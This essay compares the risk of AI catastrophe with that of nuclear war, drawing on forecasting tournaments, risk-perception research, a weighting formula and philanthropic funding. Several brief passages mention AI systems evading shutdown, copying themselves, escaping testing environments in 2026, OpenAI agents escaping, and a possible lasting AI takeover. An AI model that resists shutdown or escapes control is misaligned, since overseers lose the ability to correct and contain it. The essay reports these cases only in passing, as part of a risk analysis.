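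The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which is a good reason to prefer group medians to any one person's estimate.

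Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run extinction risk. An earlier analysis that Karger describes in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* helps explain this. He and his colleagues compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found that they gave similar short-run forecasts. If both groups expect much the same from the next few years, events in those years will provide little evidence about which group is right.

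Reciprocal scoring seemed to give a clearer answer, since the people best at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) offer some support for treating skill at this task as a sign of accuracy. They randomly assigned people to predict either real outcomes or superforecasters' forecasts. The two groups were equally accurate about the outcomes, and both beat a control group. However, they tested the method on questions whose answers they could check. People who are good at predicting superforecasters will share any mistake that superforecasters make about extinction.

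### Why debate changed so few minds

The estimates would be easier to trust if months of argument had brought the two groups together. Karger reports that the AI experts' median for extinction by AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3% during the tournament, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The superforecasters' change widened the gap, but the experts' larger change narrowed it overall, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6. Karger is reluctant to attribute even the experts' change to persuasion, because the news at the time may have reassured them. Many experts also dropped out, which makes the changes harder to interpret.

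Karger and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, say their most puzzling scientific question is why participants' estimates did not converge. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions would agree once they all know each other's estimates. But the tournament's participants started from different assumptions. Some thought the world was fragile and others thought it was resilient, and no argument about AI alone would settle that disagreement.

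The quality of the debate varied. Karger remembers experts who cited Ord's book as the basis for their forecasts and superforecasters who replied that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. Those exchanges were unproductive, but people sometimes changed their forecasts when someone pointed out a specific fact they had missed. Participants typed their arguments on an online platform, and no moderator helped them find the source of a disagreement.

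The payments didn't solve the problem either. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners got cash, so a participant could earn a prize for explaining her own view well without taking anyone else's seriously.

In the tournament's published paper, Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when they were unlikely to be embarrassed by the outcome. They found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated other people's long-run forecasts. The overestimate looks like bias. The extreme long-run forecasts are weaker evidence of bias, because someone could sincerely think that AI will be fairly safe until it becomes much more capable.

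### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

Some readers of the XPT results suspected that the participants hadn't engaged with AI for long enough. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the follow-up project tested this with 22 people in April and May 2023. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and to agree on what evidence would change their minds.

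The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the XPT. The 11 concerned participants included AI safety researchers. Effective altruists, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended this group. For eight weeks the two groups read background material, debated online and on video calls, and questioned AI specialists. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

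The sceptics and the concerned group all estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were starting to respond to AI after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

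Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main obstacle to agreement. The groups' median estimates of the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 were 32% and 1%, which means the disagreement was not mainly about whether a few people would survive.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that the concerned and sceptical groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median date by which they expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics, though both groups expected very capable AI by 2100.

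The groups also reasoned differently. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and often started from the arrival of humans, which led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and might change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The change is small partly because the sceptics gave such a finding only about a 1% chance. They said it would raise their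 estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The models that broke out of testing environments in 2026 are closer to the evidence the sceptics wanted than any theoretical argument is, though escaping from a test does not demonstrate all the abilities in the question.

Another crux for the concerned group was whether two major powers would fight a war lasting at least a year before 2030. Karger thinks this may reflect a fear that governments at war would spend heavily on AI. If so, a forecast about AI alone still depends partly on the chance of a great-power war, which is also the most obvious route to nuclear catastrophe.

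Disagreements persist in other fields too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported that they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. Many academic opponents can at least run an experiment together, which nobody can do for extinction.

### Percentages and odds give very different answers

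When the XPT's organisers asked members of the public for percentages, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 5% from all causes and 2% from AI. The organisers then showed the same people ten known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time, respondents gave their estimates by filling in the missing number in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for all causes and 1 in 30 million for AI, with the AI estimate about 600,000 times lower than before.

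The organisers changed both the format and the examples at once, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The format could matter because people asked for a percentage may write a small round number for anything they consider very unlikely. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause extinction at about 15%. The examples could also have lowered people's answers. When the researchers removed the rarest examples in a follow-up, several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. They seem to have meant "about as unlikely as anything here", whatever the number was.

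Examples can also make people more accurate. During the interview, Karger asked his host, Luisa Rodriguez, to estimate the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. A single guess proves little, and hers could be checked only because the true figure is known. Nobody can tell whether the examples corrected or distorted people's estimates of extinction risk.

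The ranking may be more reliable than the estimates themselves. If a new answer format shrinks every estimate by the same factor, the order stays the same. AI's median was 40% of the median for all causes when people answered in percentages and 50% when they answered in odds, so AI's relative position hardly changed even though both medians fell sharply. Only a similar comparison for nuclear war could show whether its position is equally stable.

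When Karger gave the interview in 2024, the Institute had not tried the odds format on superforecasters or experts. Both groups should be less sensitive to it than the public, because superforecasters have practice with small probabilities and many experts had settled views beforehand. But even an effect tens of thousands of times smaller than the one on the public would still exceed the eightfold gap between the two groups' estimates for AI.

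### What lies behind the two sets of numbers

Forecasters have more evidence about nuclear war than about AI, but that evidence is limited. The world has gone 81 years without a nuclear war since 1945. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) mentions guesses of 1% and 0.01% for the yearly chance that humanity wipes itself out, and notes that some people guess higher. If those were instead the yearly chances of a nuclear war, the world would have had a 44% chance of getting through 81 years without one at the higher rate, and a 99% chance at the lower. The peaceful record therefore favours the lower rate by only a little over 2 to 1. Yet the chance of nuclear war between now and 2100 would be 52% at the higher rate and 0.7% at the lower.

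Near misses are evidence about the probability of nuclear war, but people interpret them in opposite ways. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the Soviet naval officer Vasili Arkhipov opposed firing a nuclear torpedo from his submarine and may have prevented a war on his own. One person might conclude that the world was extremely lucky, and another that there was usually someone in a position to say no. If there were five such incidents and each had a 10% chance of ending in war, the chance of at least one war was 41%. If each had a 1% chance, it was 5%. We know roughly how many incidents there were from the historical record, but not how likely each was to end in war.

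A quiet period does not show that war is becoming less deadly. A few extreme conflicts account for so many deaths that, according to *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), inferring a rise or fall in violence from the historical figures is naive. History can help forecasters estimate only the chance that a nuclear war starts. To estimate whether one would cause extinction, they have to rely on disputed models of soot, climate and food.

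For AI there is no comparable history, so forecasters depend on trends and arguments. Trends help predict capabilities, and in the XPT a simple rule that extended them did at least as well as the participants. They help much less in predicting whether a very capable system would try to harm people or be able to. For that, forecasters must judge a chain of claims. Suppose catastrophe requires three things: AI becomes capable enough, it pursues dangerous goals, and people fail to stop it. Someone who gives each step a 10% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets 0.1% overall, while someone who gives each step 60% gets 22%. Those results are close to the medians of the sceptics and the concerned group, respectively, and neither requires an extreme opinion about any single step.

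CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that a single probability can hide this kind of ignorance. Its example is a die with a star on one side, no star on two sides, and three sides that nobody has seen. The star has at least a 1 in 6 chance of coming up, and at most a 4 in 6 chance. CSET suggests reporting both limits, which mathematicians call belief and plausibility. A forecaster who did this would probably give a much wider range for an AI catastrophe than for a nuclear one, and the ranges could overlap even if their midpoints were far apart. Reporting wide ranges would be more honest, but it would often leave the two risks unranked.

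### Would anyone be here to notice?

Survivorship bias means drawing conclusions from the cases that survived and overlooking the ones that didn't. A man who has survived five rounds of Russian roulette would be making this mistake if he decided that the game was safe. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) applies the idea to Earth. The planet's long survival can't show that planet-destroying events are rare, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has escaped them.

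*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) puts this into a simple model. Let P be the probability that a particular catastrophe happened in the past, and Q the probability that humans would have survived it. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that people alive today have the catastrophe in their past is

PQ / (1 – P + PQ).

Suppose a catastrophe had a 50% chance of happening and humanity had a 10% chance of surviving it. The chance that survivors would find the catastrophe in their past is about 9%, so if they judged the danger by their own history, they would underestimate it more than fivefold. If humanity had no chance of surviving it, no one would ever find such a catastrophe in their past, however likely it had been.

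The size of this bias for nuclear war depends on Q. The superforecasters' medians imply about a 98% chance that a nuclear catastrophe would leave survivors. With P still at 50%, the formula then gives 49.5%, so the bias almost disappears. If the Cuban missile crisis had ended in nuclear war, people would very probably be alive today to remember it. There would be fewer of them, though, and philosophers disagree about whether that affects the bias. If it does, and the war would have halved today's population, Q is effectively 50% and the formula gives 33%. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* treats the bias in war statistics as negligible before 1960 and considerably larger since, because of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction.

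Survivorship bias therefore gives some reason to raise estimates of nuclear risk, but not by a large factor. It gives almost no reason to raise estimates for AI, because hardly anyone bases those on the number of years without an AI catastrophe.

Tegmark and Bostrom avoided the bias by using the ages of planets and the Earth's relatively late formation. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that catastrophes outside human control destroy a planet like ours less than once in a billion years. There is no equivalent estimate for nuclear weapons or AI, since nobody has observed other civilisations that built them.

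### Specialists or superforecasters?

The case for trusting superforecasters rests on their track record, which most specialists lack, but that record comes from much shorter-term questions. Rosenberg and colleagues note that the average question in one large comparison of superforecasters with other forecasters stayed open for 214 days. A forecast made in 2022 about the year 2100 covers a period more than 100 times as long. Rosenberg and colleagues also cite research by Tetlock and colleagues on 25-year forecasts, in which experts beat simple historical averages on some types of question but were much less accurate than on forecasts of two years or less.

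Specialists' estimates deserve more trust when a field is changing quickly, because the past is a poor guide and knowledge of the latest work matters more. The XPT's AI results support this to some extent. But knowing what models can do is different from knowing whether they will kill everyone, and the experts who predicted benchmark results accurately were not consistently more worried than those who got them wrong.

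Recruitment could have distorted both groups' estimates. Three superforecasters told Karger they didn't want to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. The most alarmed specialists may also have stayed away, because they preferred to spend the time reducing the dangers. If so, superforecasters as a whole would give lower estimates than those in the tournament, and specialists as a whole might give higher ones. But the tournament's experts included many effective altruists, who tend to worry about AI more than other specialists do.

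Averaging the two groups' estimates could mislead, because the true probability may lie outside their range. Karger suggests checking whether a conclusion holds under both groups' estimates. The ranking for extinction does, since both groups put AI above nuclear war, but they disagree about which is more likely to cause a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

The two groups' agreement on extinction would be stronger evidence if they had reached it independently, but both relied on the same disputed research on nuclear winter and could see Ord's very low nuclear estimate in the background material. If that research understates how deadly a nuclear winter would be, both groups may have underestimated the probability of nuclear extinction and so overestimated how far the probability of AI extinction exceeds it.

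## What would a calibrated ranking of the two risks require?

Ranking AI catastrophe against nuclear war requires judgements of both fact and value, and only the judgements of fact can be calibrated. A forecaster's 4% estimate of the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 can be too high or too low, but no event could disprove her view that extinction would be ten times as bad as a war that kills 800 million people. She can still make her ranking easy to check by estimating the probabilities first, stating her values separately and showing how she combined them. She also has to decide whether dread, a sense of unfairness and loyalty to a group should affect the ranking and, if so, at which step.

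### Should a ranking follow the public's fears?

In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency compared the public's worries with its own experts'. Radioactive waste and radiation from nuclear accidents were among the public's top five health concerns, but the experts ranked neither. The public put indoor radon, a natural radioactive gas, near the bottom of its list, though the experts rated it a high concern.

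Slovic thinks risk rankings like the public's deserve respect. In his view, experts mostly count expected deaths, while ordinary people also consider whether a risk is dreaded, involuntary, unfairly distributed or a threat to future generations. He calls the public's approach a "rival rationality", under which two hazards with the same expected death toll can reasonably get different rankings.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2001), in *The Laws of Fear*, a review of Slovic's collected papers, doubted that the data showed this. Slovic and his colleagues had given people a list of qualities to rate, and those who feared a hazard because they thought it killed many people might simply have rated it badly on all of them. Respondents also ranked smoking 9th out of 90 hazards and marijuana 85th. A belief that smoking kills far more people easily explains this gap, which fairness and voluntariness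 can hardly explain. Sunstein also found the qualities vague. "Dread" may be just another word for fear, and most risks are voluntary to some degree, since people can refuse to fly, or can move to a town with cleaner air.

Sunstein proposed testing whether ordinary people can estimate deaths about as well as experts and still rank risks differently. If they do, Slovic may be right about why the rankings differ. Friedman's survey of 100 risks comes close to this test and favours Slovic, since respondents knew the death tolls fairly well but mostly set priorities by other factors. However, nuclear war and AI catastrophe have no yearly death toll for respondents to estimate.

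Sunstein's later argument in *Probability Neglect* (2002) is more troubling for dangers like these. He argues that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad it is and give little thought to how likely it is. He cites an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee in which people would pay a median of $1 to avoid a 1% chance of a $20 penalty and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. When the threat was a painful but not dangerous electric shock, the probability made far less difference to what they would pay.

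People are bad at distinguishing small probabilities even when they feel calm. Howard Kunreuther and colleagues found that people would pay about the same for insurance whether the risk was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million. Many people also sort dangers into "safe" and "unsafe", and pay little or nothing to reduce a danger they consider safe. Someone ranking the two risks might therefore treat nuclear war as certain because it is easy to picture, and an AI catastrophe as impossible. Someone who considers both extinction risks "very unlikely" would give little weight to the superforecasters' fivefold gap between them.

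As an exception, Sunstein allows that people might do well to focus on the worst case when nobody can assign a probability. But that rule can't rank AI against nuclear war, because the worst case people usually consider for both is human extinction.

The dispute continued in the *Harvard Law Review*. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, criticised Sunstein for overlooking how cultural values influence what people fear. Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, replied that cultural cognition is itself a product of limited rationality. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answered that anyone with a real commitment to democracy cannot simply dismiss popular views of risk as errors.

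Sunstein and Kahan and colleagues agree on more than this exchange suggests. Sunstein calls experts "obtuse" if they look only at the number of lives at stake, and he wants policy to reflect people's values as long as people still hold those values after reflection. Kahan and colleagues want procedures that are both rational and respectful of different worldviews. Neither position requires people to think an event more probable because it frightens them.

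### Which reactions count, and as what?

The table sorts five common reactions by what they can add to a ranking.

| Reaction | Evidence about probability | Reason of value | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dread | Little | A painful death is worse than a painless one, and living in fear is a harm in itself | How vivid the image is |
| Novelty | A short track record justifies a wider range of estimates | None | One's own unfamiliarity with the technology |
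| Control | A danger that someone can stop is less likely to do its worst | People have a stronger claim to protection from dangers they can't avoid | A general feeling of helplessness |
| Fairness | None | Harm to people who had no say in creating a danger may count for more | Anger at whoever is responsible |
| Identity | Weak, and only if the group knows the subject | The group's values, if they survive reflection | Loyalty |

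If a ranking already gives more weight to events that kill more people, adding a premium for dread would count some deaths twice, since people may dread nuclear war partly because it could kill billions. The fear itself is a separate harm, and Sunstein accepts that a government may spend money to relieve it if the relief is worth the cost, but reassuring people about nuclear war doesn't necessarily make one less likely.

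Identity is the hardest factor to classify because most people have to rely on others for their beliefs about risk. Sunstein describes a group in which one person thinks a danger is serious, a friend trusts her and agrees, and a third person gives way to them despite having doubts. A newcomer then meets three people who agree, but only one of them formed an opinion independently. The same applies to a community of forecasters or AI researchers, so the number of people who share a ranking is a poor measure of the evidence for it.

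Many of the reasons based on values apply about equally to both risks, since hardly anyone could avoid either catastrophe and many victims would have had no say in creating the danger. A reason that raises the importance of both risks by the same proportion does not change their ranking.

### A score for each risk

A simple formula can keep the probabilities and the values apart. Score each risk as

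C + W × E,

where C is the probability of a global catastrophe, E is the probability of extinction and W is the extra weight on extinction. Extinction also counts as a catastrophe, so it gets a weight of 1 through C and another W through E. Someone with a W of 0 cares only whether a catastrophe happens. Someone with a W of 9 considers extinction ten times as bad as a catastrophe that leaves survivors.

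In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' medians for 2100 were C = 2.13% and E = 0.38% for AI, and C = 4% and E = 0.074% for nuclear weapons. The table shows the scores calculated from these medians and from those of the AI experts and nuclear experts. The scores are meaningful only relative to each other and are not probabilities.

| W | AI (superforecasters) | Nuclear (superforecasters) | AI (AI experts) | Nuclear (nuclear experts) |
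|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.13 | 4.00 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| 2.33 | 3.02 | 4.17 | 19.0 | 9.3 |
| 6.11 | 4.45 | 4.45 | 30.3 | 11.4 |
| 9 | 5.55 | 4.67 | 39.0 | 13.0 |
| 100 | 40.1 | 11.4 | 312 | 63 |

With the superforecasters' medians, nuclear war ranks higher when W is below about 6.1, and AI ranks higher when W is above that. The two scores are equal when 2.13 + 0.38W = 4 + 0.074W, which gives W = 1.87/0.306. With the experts' medians, AI ranks higher even when W is 0, and its lead grows as W rises. Within this formula, a difference in values alone can therefore make two people disagree about the ranking if they both accept the superforecasters' figures, but not if they both accept the experts'.

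One way to choose W is to count only people alive today. If a typical catastrophe kills 10% of them, extinction kills ten times as many. The formula already counts extinction once as a catastrophe, so W is 9 and AI ranks higher. If a typical catastrophe kills 30%, extinction kills 3.33 times as many, so W is 2.33 and nuclear war ranks higher. The order changes at a typical toll of about 14% of humanity, or a little over a billion people.

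Because 10% was the tournament's minimum for a catastrophe, the highest W this method allows is 9. For nuclear war to rank first, the average toll has to be only slightly above that minimum. In the deadlier models of nuclear winter, well over half of humanity dies. Anyone who takes those models seriously, counts only present lives, and trusts the superforecasters' medians should probably put nuclear war first.

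This calculation assumes that AI and nuclear catastrophes with survivors kill the same share of people. If a nuclear catastrophe typically killed 30%, an AI catastrophe would have to kill about 50% for the two risks to have the same expected death toll. Forecasters have said more about the chance of passing the 10% threshold than about how far above it each death toll would be, although the ranking depends on both.

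A premium for involuntary exposure would probably matter less. Sunstein notes that in one analysis of arsenic rules, the Environmental Protection Agency added 7% to the value of reducing the risk because people could neither choose nor control their exposure. Raising only nuclear war's score by 7% would increase the break-even W from 6.1 to about 7.1. But raising only that score is hard to justify, since people have as little choice about an AI catastrophe.

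### How fragile the result is

Medians are only rough inputs to this formula. The person with the median estimate of catastrophe might have an unusual estimate of extinction, so the scores may not match any superforecaster's views. A better analysis would calculate the break-even W for each participant and report how much it varied. Another would average the participants' scores, which would give more influence to the minority with very high estimates.

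The result is sensitive to the superforecasters' estimate of the risk of extinction by AI. If that estimate were halved to 0.19%, the break-even W would rise to about 16. Counting only present lives, the order would then change at a typical death toll of 6%, which is below the tournament's minimum for a catastrophe, so nuclear war would rank higher whatever the typical toll was. If the estimate were doubled, the break-even W would fall to 2.7, and the order would change at a typical toll of 27%, again counting only present lives.

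The ranking also depends on whom one trusts about each risk. Someone could reasonably believe the nuclear experts about nuclear war and the superforecasters about AI, perhaps because she suspects that worried people are more likely to become AI safety researchers. Her figures would be 8% and 0.55% for nuclear war and 2.13% and 0.38% for AI, so nuclear war would rank first at every W. Believing the AI experts about AI and the superforecasters about nuclear war would put AI first at every W, by a wider margin than the experts' figures do.

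The break-even W also depends on the date. Nuclear war ranks first at any W in the Forecasting Research Institute's medians for 2030, for both superforecasters and experts. For 2050, the superforecasters' break-even W is 55, compared with 6.1 for 2100, while AI already ranks first at any W on the experts' figures. A government planning for the next five years and a foundation planning for the century could use the same forecasts and values and still rank the risks differently.

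### Is extinction uniquely bad?

The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested comparing three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only extinction would destroy humanity's whole future. He expected most people to disagree.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* by asking people to rank no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills 100%. They chose 80% instead of 99% to make recovery more plausible, and left out the nuclear war. In each version of the experiment, most participants ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst. The researchers then asked only those participants whether going from no deaths to 80% or from 80% to 100% was worse, and counted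 extinction as "uniquely bad" for those who chose the second.

The researchers randomly assigned people to different versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In a third, participants read a reminder that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future, but could not recover from extinction. In the last, they read that humanity would reach a future without war, crime or sadness unless it went extinct. The table shows the share who considered extinction uniquely bad.

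| Sample | No prompt | Zebras | Sterilisation | Reminder of the long term | Utopian future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British adults | 23% | 44% | 47% | 50% | 77% |
| American adults | 19% | 35% | 29% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 37% | – | – | – | 77% |
| People most concerned with existential risk | 86% | – | – | – | 95% |

In a separate study of 183 Americans, 78% called human extinction bad, and on average they thought reducing the risk deserved somewhat more priority than education or health care. But without a prompt, most British and American participants seem to have thought mainly of the victims, and a catastrophe that kills 80% of people has nearly as many victims as one that kills everyone.

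The people most concerned with existential risk came from effective altruist newsletters and social media groups. Only 28 of them answered the question without a prompt, but the gap between 86% and 23% is too large to be chance. This gap could help explain why effective altruists give AI more priority than the public does. Even if two groups assign the same probabilities, the one that puts much more weight on extinction will tend to rank AI higher.

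It is less clear whether the public's lower weight would survive the reflection that Sunstein asks for. The reminder about the long term doubled the share of British participants who considered extinction uniquely bad, to 50%, and participants who did better on a test of careful thinking were more likely to hold that view. Schubert and colleagues take this as a sign that more people might agree with Parfit if they thought harder. But the reminder mentioned only considerations that favour Parfit's answer, and about six in ten American participants still rejected that answer. A fairer test would give people the best arguments on both sides and ask them again some weeks later.

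These answers don't give a value for W directly, because the smaller catastrophe in the experiment killed 80% of people. Suppose someone thinks a catastrophe with survivors is bad in proportion to its death toll, and that extinction is worse than any of these but not uniquely bad. In her view, extinction is at most twice as bad as the 80% catastrophe. If a typical catastrophe kills 10% of people, the 80% catastrophe is 8 times as bad and extinction is between 8 and 16 times as bad, so her W is between 7 and 15. AI would then rank first on the superforecasters' figures. If a typical catastrophe kills 30% instead, her W is between 1.7 and 4.3, and nuclear war ranks first. She could therefore agree with most of the public about extinction and still arrive at either ranking.

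Counting future people can make W far larger. Schubert and colleagues cite Bostrom's estimate that humanity could have at least 10^16 more lives of normal length. If a catastrophe kills 800 million people, that estimate makes W about 12 million. With W that large, C hardly matters, and AI ranks above nuclear war on the superforecasters' figures because they consider it the more likely cause of extinction.

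People can resist such a large weight in two main ways. They can doubt that it is good to bring happy people into existence. When the researchers asked the 183 Americans whether this makes the world better, the average answer was close to neutral. They can also doubt that the future will be good enough. Participants on average expected it to be only about as good as the present.

Someone who does accept a huge W needs to add another term to the formula, for existential catastrophes that leave survivors. The utopian version of the experiment guaranteed a full recovery from the 80% catastrophe, but no one can guarantee that after a nuclear war. By the superforecasters' median forecasts, if about 8% of nuclear catastrophes with survivors led to permanent collapse, nuclear war would threaten the long-run future as much as extinction by AI does. The chance of a lasting AI takeover without mass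 deaths would raise AI's score again. The tournament's catastrophe and extinction questions covered neither possibility.

### Why the larger risk need not get the next dollar

Even perfectly accurate estimates of both risks would not settle where to spend money. The benefit of an extra dollar is the size of the risk multiplied by the share of it that the dollar removes. That share depends on how tractable the problem is (how much progress a given amount of work produces) and on how much others already spend, because the first grants in a field usually fund the most promising work.

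At a W of 9, the superforecasters' scores are 5.55 for AI and 4.67 for nuclear war. Suppose, with invented figures, that the world spends $1 billion a year on preventing AI catastrophe and $200 million on preventing nuclear war, and that a 1% increase in spending on either risk reduces it by 0.1%. An extra $10 million would increase spending on preventing AI catastrophe by 1% and lower the AI score by about 0.006. Spent on preventing nuclear war, it would be a 5% increase and lower that score by about 0.023. The extra money should therefore go to preventing nuclear war, where it would do about four times as much good, even though nuclear war is the smaller risk.

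If nuclear work were a tenth as tractable, the dollar should go to AI. It should also go to AI if the world already spent $4 billion on preventing nuclear war, since $10 million would then raise spending by only 0.25%. Disagreements about priority may therefore come from different beliefs about budgets and what works, even among people who give the risks the same scores.

### What each field already receives

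Private funding for work on nuclear risk fell by two-thirds between 2018 and 2021, from $83.7 million to $27.2 million in grants, according to the forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supported the field since the 1980s, announced its exit in 2021. Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding* reports that the foundation's departure hit nuclear security harder than the other fields it was leaving, partly because few other foundations fund nuclear work.

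Some money has come back. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025), a group of funders launched a joint fund in April 2025 with up to $10.2 million. Carnegie committed up to $4 million over two years. The fund is useful in a field this size, but it is far smaller than the fall in yearly grants between 2018 and 2021.

AI safety may soon have much more funding. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a forecast by Alexander Berger, who runs the foundation Coefficient Giving. In September 2026, he predicted that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Anthropic did so in November. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that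 its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of theirs.

That money is for charity of every kind, and donors could spend some of it on nuclear risk. But if only 1% of Berger's $40 billion went to AI safety, that would be $400 million a year, about 15 times the nuclear grants counted for 2021. Stan reports that Redwood Research, a non-profit that helped investigate the escape of OpenAI's agents, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. That one grant is already larger than all the nuclear grants counted for 2021 combined, though Redwood may spend it over several years.

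These figures seem to favour giving the next private dollar to nuclear work, but government spending complicates the comparison. 80,000 Hours guesses that governments and others together spend between $1 billion and $10 billion a year on preventing nuclear war. If a foundation pays for the same kind of work as governments do, its grant adds very little to that total. If it pays for work that governments neglect or can't do themselves, such as independent criticism of their nuclear plans, the $27 million is a better guide to how much an extra dollar would achieve. A fair comparison would also have to include what AI companies spend on making their own systems safe, with an estimate of how much of that they would have spent anyway to make a better product.

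Money may not be the main constraint on either field. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* calls for people to found new AI safety initiatives because there are "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". A funder looking for founders presumably has more money than good projects to spend it on. In nuclear policy, heads of state make the most important decisions, and even an excellent research group may have no influence on them. There is much less evidence about how much risk either kind of work removes than about how much it costs.

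When money will be available also matters to a donor. Much of the money for AI safety comes from people whose wealth depends on AI companies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what would happen if those companies lost 80% of their value within two years. One commenter suggested that funding might be worth much less in that case. If slow progress caused the crash, the danger would become less urgent as the money ran out. If a financial panic caused it while the technology kept improving, AI safety groups could lose their funding when they most needed it. Nuclear risk would remain in either case, so a donor might keep some money for it outside AI shares.

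### Work that lowers both risks

Some projects are worth funding whichever risk ranks higher. The forecaster in the earlier invented example put the total chance of catastrophe at 7%, including 2% for a nuclear war that AI helps to start. A project that halved that 2% would lower her total to 6%, whether she counted the reduction as nuclear safety or AI safety.

Such a project might test how AI-assisted warning systems handle false alarms, or help nuclear powers agree that only a person may order a launch. By contrast, NTI (2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative's report on its work in 2025, describes a bipartisan task force on how the United States should respond as more countries consider acquiring nuclear weapons. The task force's work would mainly lower nuclear risk, while research on supervising very capable AI systems would mainly lower AI risk.

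Work on AI in nuclear command still isn't automatically the best choice for someone who cares most about extinction. The superforecasters' medians imply that about 2% of nuclear catastrophes would lead to extinction, compared with 18% of AI catastrophes. If a nuclear war that AI helped to start were as survivable as any other, preventing one would do less for humanity's survival than preventing a typical AI catastrophe. When W is 0, reducing the probability of either catastrophe by one percentage point is worth the same. When W is 9, the reduction for AI catastrophe is worth about 2.2 times as much, and at very high values of W it is worth nearly 10 times as much. A donor who gives extinction that much weight should prefer the work on nuclear command only if it costs no more than about a tenth as much for each point of risk it removes.
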